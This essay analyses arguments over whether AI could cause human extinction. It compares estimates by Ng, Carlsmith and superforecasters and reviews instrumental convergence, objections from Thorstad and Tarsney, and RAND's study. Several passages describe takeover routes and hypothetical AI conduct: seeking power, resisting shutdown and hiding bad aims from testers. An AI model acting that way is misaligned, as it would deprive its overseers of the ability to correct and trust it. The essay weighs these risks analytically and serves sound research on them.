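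In October 2023, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source software. Geoffrey Hinton replied that his own case did not fit such a conspiracy, since he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". Both remarks appear in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Hinton's reply is a good answer to the claim that the fear is only a lobbying tactic, but a company could still exploit the fear in its lobbying, even if its own staff sincerely held it.

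The events of September 2026 are also hard to explain as a campaign. Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic when he did. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that her publication's reporting on the wave of posts had found "imitation rather than coordination", and that technology workers had turned the format of Coxon's resignation post into a joke within days.

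If we suspect someone's motives, we should give their warning less weight. Suppose a company would warn of extinction with a probability of 80% if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, because the warning is good for business either way. Hearing the warning would raise our estimate that the danger is real from 5% to only about 6.6%. If the company were equally likely to warn in both cases, the estimate would stay at 5%. It would fall below 5% only if the company were for some reason more likely to warn when the danger was not real. So the argument from incentives can justify ignoring the companies' warnings, but it can't show that the risk is small.

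Ng ended his 2024 letter by admitting that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

Sceptics have interests too. Ng said in the same letter that he strongly favours open source, which strict rules on AI models could harm. He founded DeepLearning.AI and LandingAI, and The AI Corner reports that he has just raised $100 million for a tutoring company. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings "made up", runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, so a slowdown could cost him a great deal. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should discount Huang's reassurances too.

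Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI companies, focuses more on the effects of the warnings than on the motives behind them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he defends Coxon against attacks on his character and accepts that at least some companies believe what they say. But he thinks a decade of such warnings has made those companies richer, because investors put in billions more after each new alarm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the warnings also made governments want the technology, so people who were trying to slow AI down helped speed it up.

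Ng also told the senators that talk of extinction discourages students from entering the field and distracts lawmakers from AI products that are actually risky. He and Marcus may both be right about these effects, which would be a good reason for people to choose their words carefully. But an accurate warning can also have bad effects, so they aren't evidence of whether AI will kill everyone.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the argument should not be about probabilities. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026), he argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists too readily assume that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he goes further, claiming that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

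Ball is right that training language models does not teach anybody how epidemics spread, and Marcus says much the same about war. But insiders know some things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as whether their company has a plan for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger admits that Anthropic, his employer, does not yet have one, which does not flatter the company. Even if the industry did force the question of extinction on everyone else, people would still need to know how likely extinction is.

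### Safety as step-by-step engineering

Ng argues for patient engineering rather than alarm. He said in New Delhi that people can't control aeroplanes perfectly but now control them "pretty well" because engineers kept finding and fixing problems. He thinks AI is going through the same process, and he described even the attack by OpenAI's agents on the code-hosting platform Hugging Face as a set of engineering problems to solve. Huang has likewise called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one".

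This process works in aviation because people can learn from failures. A crash may kill hundreds, but investigators examine the wreckage, manufacturers change the design, and other aircraft keep flying. If a superintelligence permanently escaped human control, nobody could correct the failure, even if people survived. Elon Musk drew a similar contrast in 2023, saying that AI was more dangerous than mismanaged aircraft design because it could destroy civilisation.

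But engineers learn from near misses, ground tests and small faults as well as from disasters. If dangerous behaviour appears first in weaker AI systems, where people can survive it, and takes much the same form in stronger ones, developers may be able to fix it in time. The comparison fails if stronger systems fail in new ways, or if a system behaves well during tests and badly once nobody can correct it. Ng and Hubinger could therefore agree about present systems, whose risk Hubinger also rates as low, but disagree about whether lessons from them will apply to superintelligence.

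The aviation comparison fits poorly with Ng's views on regulation. He told the senators that regulating large AI models made as much sense as regulating high-horsepower motors, and that governments should regulate applications such as medical devices instead. But aviation authorities certify engines as well as aircraft, and an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until they have approved it. Someone who took aviation as a model for AI might well support the licensing that Ng called "colossally dumb" in 2023.

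Ng also tends to present practical safety work and concern about extinction as competing for attention. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act lists cyberattacks and loss of control in the same paragraph, so lawmakers can evidently consider both. The listing is not evidence that loss of control is likely.

Marcus rejects predictions of extinction but does not share Ng's confidence in the engineers. He writes that none of the safety research sponsored by people who fear extinction has produced a working solution to the core problem. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus also expects AI to cause deaths and thinks industry self-regulation is not enough.

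### Unsupported and vanishingly small

In his Senate statement, Ng calls extinction by AI both unsupported and extremely improbable. These two claims need different evidence. To support the first, he only has to look for good arguments and report that he found none. He had at least spoken to the people most likely to have them. If all they could offer was "it could happen", he could fairly say that they had not made their case.

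Ng has to give his own reasons for calling the risk vanishingly small. Proving a negative is difficult, but he only needs good evidence that extinction is very unlikely. People often have that kind of evidence, as geologists do about an enormous eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years.

Ng wrote that he couldn't prove AI won't cause human extinction, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't attract murderous aliens. Most readers find the alien scenario far-fetched, so the comparison encourages them to consider extinction by AI just as unlikely. Ng does not explain why the two should be equally improbable. One difference is that several companies are trying to build superintelligence.

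Soon after writing that he sees no plausible path to extinction, he describes one that he calls "a plausible scenario". Somebody asks an AI system to reduce carbon emissions, and it decides to wipe out humanity and gains the means to do so, perhaps by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons. Other AI systems fail to stop it. He seems to think that a path exists but that every step along it is improbable. This is easier to defend than "no plausible path", but it's a claim about probability and needs evidence about each step.

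As part of his evidence, Ng cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about a tsunami in California picture one and then overestimate its probability. Ng suggests that even AI scientists make this mistake about extinction. Perhaps they do, but nobody can call an estimate too high without knowing roughly what the true probability is. Kahneman's finding can explain why someone believes the probability is 10% when it is actually 0.0001%, but it is not evidence that the probability is that low.

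In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a letter he wrote the week after the Senate forum, Ng also described giving OpenAI's GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a global nuclear war. He told the model to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans are the biggest cause of them. He tried many prompts, but GPT-4 never used the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

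This is evidence against one old fear, that AI systems would follow an instruction literally and ignore everything else their users care about. A system like that would probably have started the war in at least some of the trials. But the result is weak evidence about extinction by superintelligence. GPT-4 was likely to pass this test whether or not much more capable systems will be dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A single researcher's informal trials also can't show that a failure is rarer than, say, one in a thousand, roughly the probability he needed for this step.

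Ng used "vanishingly small" to describe the risk from accidental misalignment, and he is less dismissive of deliberate misuse. He wrote that the possibility of a terrorist or a state using AI to build a biological weapon deserves more study, though he had seen no evidence that AI would help greatly with the whole process. If a tool speeds up a step that makes up 10% of the work, at least 90% of the work remains. He also asked Congress to fund government agencies to develop realistic disaster scenarios and estimate the probability of each, which suggests that he did not consider his own figures final.

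Ng named a warning sign for biological weapons. He expects AI to let drug companies create many new cures quickly and cheaply before it lets a poorly funded group design dangerous organisms. The cures might not come first, since drugs, unlike weapons, have to pass trials. Other people can still check for this sign, but he gave no comparable one for an AI takeover.

In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who has written a book about prediction, distinguishes more clearly between the strength of the evidence and the probability of catastrophe. She thinks forecasts of AI catastrophe vary so widely because "we are clueless", and therefore tell us little about the world. Like Hinton, she still has a best guess, though she admits that little supports it. She thinks superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on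 past questions, are probably closer to the truth with their low estimates than the more pessimistic experts.

### The demand for a mechanism

Marcus makes the complaint about missing mechanisms more precisely than Ng. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that machines are superintelligent and want to take over, and that nobody can unplug them. Even then, he writes, somebody has to explain how this would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knows of is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. He finds the book's explanation weak and unconvincing.

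His objection is strongest against extinction in the strict sense. He is right that defeating humanity is different from killing every human being, since a machine that had taken power might leave many people alive. The objection is weaker against the fear of permanently losing control.

Some people have proposed ways that AI could cause human extinction, and CNN put several of them to specialists in a September 2026 report carried by Scripps News. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, suggested that a superintelligent system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Soares suggested that it could instead create organisms in an automated laboratory.

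Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks this overlooks how hard it is to make such a virus. He compared the process to assembling Lego without instructions, where the order and the temperature matter and one misplaced piece can ruin everything. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. He also noted that anybody can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, but such weapons remain rare because governments control the materials.

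Nuclear weapons raise similar difficulties. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, needed somebody to carry it in on a USB drive, though this also shows that an isolated system can be reached if a person helps. Herbert Lin of Stanford University said that very few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons.

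These are good reasons to think the proposed routes would be difficult, and they come from people with relevant expertise. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because existing safeguards have only had to stop humans and are untested against an opponent much more capable than any person. Xing's record of chemical weapons, for example, shows how well governments control people who have blueprints and limited skill.

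Khlaaf's more general objection is that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be false. Otherwise, she said, they resemble religious arguments. Whether the warnings fail this test depends on their wording. The prediction that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030 is easy to falsify, because it is false if anyone is alive on 1 January 2031. The claim that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade is much harder to falsify, because humanity's survival would not show that extinction had been impossible.

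Hubinger's "more than 10%" is somewhere in between. If the true probability of extinction by 2036 were 10%, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving, so survival would be only slight evidence against his estimate. Survival for a century would likewise be only slight evidence for Ng's "vanishingly small" over a 1% estimate, since both make it very likely. So if Khlaaf's standard rules out Hubinger's warning, it also rules out Ng's confident reassurance.

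It would be more useful to ask for predictions that people can check before the deadline, and some of the scenarios include them. Soares worries about robots that can build energy infrastructure, factories and more robots, after which humanity would "silently cross the point of no return". Even if the crossing were silent, the robots would be easy to see. CNN pointed out that Musk has not yet delivered his Optimus robots to consumers on schedule, let alone had them build one another. As long as that remains true, this particular scenario can't happen, though someone who thinks an AI system could kill everyone with a virus would have no reason to expect robot factories first.

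Xing wants more than checkable predictions. He accepts "handwaving" about superintelligence in casual conversation, but he thinks laws need a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences. Although a complete chain would be persuasive, its last links concern machines that nobody has built, so the people who are worried could supply it only when those machines were close to existing.

### Foreseeing the outcome without the method

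Soares thinks his critics are asking for the wrong thing. He told CNN that he is worried about an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and make its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced, not about one that takes people's weapons. He and others argue that once AI improves itself without human help, it will find methods that people can't imagine.

He also answers Marcus's question about why everybody would die. If the machines had a goal that more computers would help them achieve, and no reason to preserve a habitat for people, he argues, they would make the world uninhabitable for people.

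It is often reasonable to predict an outcome without knowing how it will happen. A beginner who plays chess against the world champion can be almost certain of losing, even though she can't predict the champion's moves. If she could, she would be as good as the champion, so it would be silly to ask her to describe exactly how she will lose.

However, a beginner has good evidence that a chess champion will beat her. Champions have beaten beginners countless times, the rules are fixed, and she knows that her opponent wants to win. Nobody has a similar record for superintelligence, and people disagree about what it would want. The result also depends on the starting position. The beginner would probably win if the champion started with only a king and two pawns. Xing and Khlaaf in effect argue that an AI system would start with a large handicap, because it would need materials, laboratories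 and time for experiments that might fail. Soares expects that enough intelligence would overcome any such handicap. They disagree about the physical world as well as about intelligence, and the chess comparison can't resolve that disagreement.

If Soares is right that a misaligned superintelligence would find a way to cause extinction that people can't foresee, the lack of a detailed method is little evidence against that outcome. A vivid story about a virus or a robot army is also little evidence for it, because the real method would probably be something else. The case would rest on reasons for thinking that somebody will build a superintelligence, that its aims will conflict with human survival, and that nobody will stop it in time.

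His reply also gives no date. Someone who fully accepts it might be 95% sure that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone within months. Her probability of extinction from this cause by the end of 2030 should then be about 1.9% if she thinks there is a 2% chance that one will exist by the middle of that year, and about 38% if she thinks the chance is 40%.

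## Arguments from theory: chains of steps and their probabilities

An argument that combines the chance that a superintelligence will exist with the chance that it would kill everyone has two steps. People who estimate the risk from AI often use longer chains. They list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. Engineers use a similar method for accidents at nuclear power stations, but they have records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas nobody has such records for AI systems seizing power.

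Andrew Ng used this method in his Senate statement, and the researcher Joseph Carlsmith used it in a report on AI systems that seek power. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 500,000.

### Ng's three steps

Ng presented his calculation as a Fermi estimate, a rough figure built from several guesses. His scenario has three steps:

- One of the world's leading AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He put this below 0.1%, because advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law, and because he thinks they are already very good at avoiding accidental harm.
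- The other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it. He put this below 1%, because companies and universities are getting better at identifying risks from AI.
- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone. He put this below 1% too. Killing every human within a century would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable, he reasoned, and governments guard the tools that might do that, such as nuclear weapons.

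Multiplying 0.1% by 1% by 1% gives a 1 in 10 million chance over 100 years. At that rate, he wrote, we would expect this cause to wipe out humanity about once in a billion years.

He described the calculation as hypothetical and used it to show senators how to build such an estimate. He admitted that it relied on "debatable assumptions", such as that the system responsible would be a leading one. It would be unfair to treat 1 in 10 million as his considered forecast, but he gave no other calculation to support calling the risk vanishingly small.

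None of the three inputs comes from a measured frequency. People naturally say "less than 1%" when something seems very unlikely, but they use the same words for probabilities of 1 in 50 and 1 in 50,000. Such errors also multiply, so if each of Ng's guesses were ten times too low, the product would be a thousand times too low, and the correct answer would be 1 in 10,000.

### Carlsmith's six steps

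*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. The paper covers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

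In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of the same six steps. The table shows both sets of estimates, and the running products give the probability that every step up to that point holds.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters (median) | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
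| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

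Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He doubted the incentives to build systems that plan a little, because collections of specialised programs that don't plan might do most of the useful work. He was more uncertain about how hard it would be to make the systems safe. Developers can measure what a system does but can't directly control what it aims at, but he thought that training hard against visible attempts to gain power might work quite well. He expected warnings, regulation and ordinary commercial caution to prevent some of the damage, but also expected the less responsible companies to take risks and pressure the rest to follow. He noted that a trillion dollars of damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of all human power.

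His total was about 5%. Using low and high values for the steps, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gave no new figures for the separate steps, so readers can't tell which steps he had changed his mind about. He also had more general doubts, because visions of the future as specific as this one usually turn out to be wrong, and because the people he discussed AI with were mostly friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

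Carlsmith's report became a standard reference. For instance, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches the review's claims to Carlsmith's premises.

Carlsmith's chain has no step for extinction and no 2030 deadline. Multiplying his other numbers by an invented 20% chance that the systems exist in time and an invented 25% chance that the loss of power kills everyone before the end of 2030 gives about 0.4%.

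### Where the factor of 500,000 comes from

Ng's and Carlsmith's estimates differ partly because they are for different events. Ng's catastrophe kills everyone, whereas Carlsmith's can leave people alive but permanently powerless. But Ng allowed a century and Carlsmith about 50 years, which makes the gap slightly more surprising.

Ng's 0.1% chance that a leading system goes rogue corresponds roughly to Carlsmith's first four rows, which multiply to 14%, about 135 times as high. Ng then gave the rogue system a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping notice and gaining the means to kill everyone. Carlsmith gave 38% for everything after the trillion dollars of damage, which is about 3,800 times as high. They therefore disagree much more about whether people could contain an AI system that had gone wrong than about whether AI systems will go wrong.

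Ng's low figure for that later part depends on how he treated the connection between his steps. When two events are connected, the probability of both is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other *given that the first has happened*. Suppose a house has two smoke alarms, and each is out of action on one night in a hundred. Both are out on one night in 10,000 if they fail independently, but on one night in a hundred if both run on mains electricity and fail only during power cuts.

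Ng expected other AI systems to catch a rogue one on the grounds that people in general are getting better at spotting risks. That might justify a 1% chance of missing a typical malfunction, but the relevant figure for his chain is the chance of missing a rogue system when it is one of the best there is, has already adopted a murderous goal, and its developers have failed to prevent this. Other companies probably use similar training methods, so their systems might have the same fault, and a leading system might be good at hiding. Suppose the chance of missing it is therefore 30%, and a system that has escaped notice has a 10% chance of gaining the means to kill everyone. If the chance of going rogue is still 0.1%, the product is about 1 in 33,000, or 300 times Ng's answer.

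Carlsmith correctly made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. Conditional probabilities are still hard to estimate well, because a forecaster has to vividly imagine a world she thinks is unlikely and judge what would happen next.

Connections between steps can also lower the product. If AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments might ban them, which would make a larger disaster less likely. Carlsmith thought such corrections plausible, since countries cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents and have largely avoided human cloning. But he also thought people can notice a problem without solving it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments have discussed it since the 1960s, and the problem is still getting worse. Ng's calculation comes close to assuming that a warning is enough to end the danger.

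### One route, many routes and the number of steps

Ng's chain follows one kind of disaster, in which a single leading system decides to kill everyone. The probabilities of separate routes to extinction add up, so leaving some out makes the total too low. But even a hundred separate routes, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, would together come to only about 1 in 100,000. A critic who wants to show that Ng's answer is badly wrong needs at least one route far more likely than his.

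Carlsmith regarded his 5% as a lower bound for the same reason. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if commercial incentives were weak. He thought cases like this might add a percentage point or two. He also left out disasters in which people use obedient AI systems to take power, because his report was about systems that seek power against their makers' intentions.

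The number of steps can also distort the answer. Most people hesitate to say that a step is 99% likely, even when it is. Someone who divides a catastrophe into 20 steps and never goes above 90% for any of them can't get a total higher than about 12%, whatever the evidence. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares has objected to Carlsmith's approach on similar grounds. He thinks it may be more natural to assume that things can go wrong in many ways and that survival requires many conditions to hold. If survival requires five things to go right and the same person gives each of them 90%, her probability of disaster is 41%.

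Carlsmith accepted the problem, but he didn't think people should stop dividing claims into parts. In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must happen for it to be true. Someone who is asked directly whether AI will disempower humanity may picture the outcome and forget that companies first have to build the systems, misjudge them, release them and fail to contain them.

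Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave a 65% probability to the systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe ones, and 20% to the resulting harm being an existential catastrophe. These multiply to about 5%, which matches his first estimate. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because he already knew the first answer and had tried to make his numbers consistent.

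### What the superforecasters changed

The superforecasters gave a 42% chance that the systems would be possible, in demand and hard to make safe, which is twice Carlsmith's figure. But they were far more optimistic than he was about the later steps. They thought a trillion dollars of damage was much less likely, and gave only a 5% chance that such damage would grow into the loss of nearly all human power.

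Their last figure, 40%, is harder to interpret because it concerns whether the permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith saw as largely a philosophical question. Someone might think that people could live well under machine rule, or that the machines' own future would be valuable. Without this step, the two totals are 5.4% and 0.5%, which differ by a factor of about 10, compared with about 25 when the step is included.

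When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole chain directly, their median answer was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six steps. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain the gap. The gap could also come from multiplying medians, because a forecaster near the median on one step may be far from it on the next, so the product may not match any forecaster's own estimate.

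Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response, because he found few of the superforecasters' written reasons persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their skill on questions whose answers nobody can check for decades. The exercise showed that the superforecasters, like Ng, differ from Carlsmith mainly over whether people would contain a system that had already done serious harm.

### Uncertain inputs

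Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of making safe systems is a single number, but he might have been equally comfortable with 20% or 60%. In a 2022 essay, Alex Bates studied how this kind of uncertainty affects the final answer. Bates collected a range of estimates for steps like Carlsmith's, drew one value at random from each range, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The risk of catastrophe was below 1% in about a third of the simulated worlds and above 35% in about 8% of them.

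Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each is either 10% or 90% likely, but we have no idea which. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is 12.5%. However, of the eight possible combinations, one has a risk of 73%, three have a risk of 8%, and the other four are below 1%. Most of the average comes from the one combination in which all three steps are likely.

Bates summarised the simulations with a geometric mean of odds, an average that gives less influence to a few high values, and got 1.6%. The ordinary average was about 9.65%. Readers disagreed about which average was appropriate. A geometric mean is a reasonable choice for combining the opinions of several experts, but one person who is unsure which of several probabilities applies should use the ordinary average. If a bet has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and both cases are equally likely, her overall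 chance of winning is 25%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

Bates's result shows that a person can, without contradiction, believe that AI is probably quite safe and put the risk near 10%. It doesn't show that the risk is 1.6%. The result also means that good evidence about a single step could change the total risk a great deal. In the three-step example, learning that one step is only 10% likely cuts the average risk from 12.5% to 2.5%.

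### Why many goals might lead to a search for power

Carlsmith's chain depends heavily on whether AI systems would try to gain power that nobody meant them to have. The usual reason for expecting this is *instrumental convergence*, an idea popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some things, such as resources and continued existence, are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if survival is not itself one of its goals.

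Carlsmith thinks this makes AI different from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and it can't outwit the people trying to contain it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. They measured the power of a position by how well a system could do from there, averaged over a wide range of possible goals. They proved that, in many simple environments, the best strategy for most goals is to move towards positions with more power. For example, a machine might have to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, being switched off, while the right door lets it choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it should go right three times out of four. If the right door led to 999 outcomes, that would rise to 99.9% of the time.

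The random goals represent the ignorance of somebody who can't tell what training has produced, not how developers choose a system's goals. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds other limits in the earlier theorems, which assume that the system adds up rewards over time and make detailed assumptions about its surroundings. He set out a more general version and concluded that the idea contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much. Without knowing a system's goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power, because a laboratory would be more useful for some goals and a television station for others. The prediction is stronger when a system has a good chance of gaining nearly total power, since that would help with almost any goal.

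Tarsney also explains that a tendency to seek power would lead to catastrophe only if developers failed to train it out and the system could do enormous harm. Supporters of the argument usually add that intelligence does not bring good aims. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not give it the aim of winning.

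Punishing a system for seeking power might not stop it. Power often helps a system do what its trainers reward, so *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishment could teach it to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching closely.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals. He denies that this gets anyone close to a catastrophe, and he separates three claims that people often run together:

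- *Goal Realization*: power would help many different agents achieve their goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: many different agents would probably pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many different agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control in an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad argues that reaching Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires showing that AI systems would care so little about people that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain more power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and most would dislike it.

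A misaligned system wouldn't necessarily disempower humans, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad thinks the argument works only if systems either care far too little about human disempowerment or care about something else so much that it outweighs everything.

Those who expect severe misalignment usually give two reasons. One is that developers reward the wrong thing. In one example that Thorstad discusses, a program rewarded for leaving few tomato plants visibly dry learned to put a bucket over its head. In Russell's fictional example, a superintelligence gives everybody tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. The other reason is that a system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One program learned to open chests with keys but came to treat the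 keys as a goal, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad answers that these programs were very simple, whereas modern language models have learned from a vast range of human writing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everybody tumours, it refused and gave good moral reasons. He expects broader training to make severe errors rarer, as it does in people.

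Thorstad is right that the old examples don't show misalignment on the scale needed for a catastrophe. But his conversation with GPT-4o, like Ng's trials with GPT-4, is weak evidence about much more capable systems. It shows that the model could identify what people would consider right, but a system could do that and still act badly. Thorstad notes that a system with bad aims would have a reason to hide them, and such a system would have given him the same answer.

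Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. As Tarsney wrote about an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad mostly argues that the claim lacks support and does not try to prove it false. A reader persuaded by this argument might cut Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems to 10%, which would lower the total to about 1.3%. To reach Ng's 1 in 10 million by changing only that step, the reader would have to put it below 1 in a million, and pointing out gaps in an argument can't justify that much confidence.

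### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a further problem, which is that the person who calculated them may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point for the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A calculation tells us how likely a disaster is *if the argument behind it is sound*. To get the probability we actually want, we have to include the chance that it isn't:

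P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, then the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

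The real rate of serious flaws is higher than the one used in that example. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a wrong dose can kill a patient. Mistakes can enter through the general theory, through the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or through the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

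*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist mentioned a probability below 1 in 10^40 in a talk about collider risks. That number follows from current theory, but a listener should be less confident than it implies, because nobody can be that sure of being right about anything in physics.

Ng's multiplication is easy to check, and it is correct. If he made a mistake, it is in the model, for example by treating connected steps as separate or by leaving out the likeliest route. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his model is badly wrong, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The calculation is:

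0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

Even someone who is 99% sure that Ng's calculation is right would get a result about a hundred times his figure. A 1% chance of error seems low for a calculation that he described as an illustration.

But the 1 in 1,000 risk under a flawed model is invented, and the total depends almost entirely on it. If that risk were one in a million, the total would stay close to Ng's 1 in 10 million. If it were 10%, the total would be about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who uses this argument to raise Ng's estimate must justify the replacement number, just as Ng must justify his. Otherwise, the same arithmetic would give a 1 in 100,000 chance to the murderous aliens in his Senate statement, or to any other scenario that someone had dismissed as extremely unlikely.

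Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, mistakes in an argument could make the true risk lower as well as higher. But when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument mostly raises the estimate. Carlsmith's 5% is far enough from zero that doubt could move it substantially in either direction. If there were a 90% chance that his argument was badly flawed, and the risk in that case were 1 in 1,000, his total would fall to about 0.6%.

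As a remedy, they suggest a second argument that does not rely on the first. If two independent arguments both imply that a risk is tiny, both would have to fail before the reassurance disappeared. In Ng's case, the second argument might be that killing every human being would be physically difficult, however an AI system came to have that goal.

### RAND's study of whether AI could succeed

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely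 spread. They then tried to disprove this, counting only the death of every human being as extinction.

The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI system launched every nuclear weapon in the world, some people would probably survive. They judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Ordinary climate change would leave places where people could live, but the team found that deliberate and much more extreme warming might not.

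Vermeer thinks none of this could happen by accident and all of it would be immensely hard. An AI system would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. He thinks it would fail if it lacked any of these abilities, but that somebody could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. According to Axios's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control, and that they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before they could.

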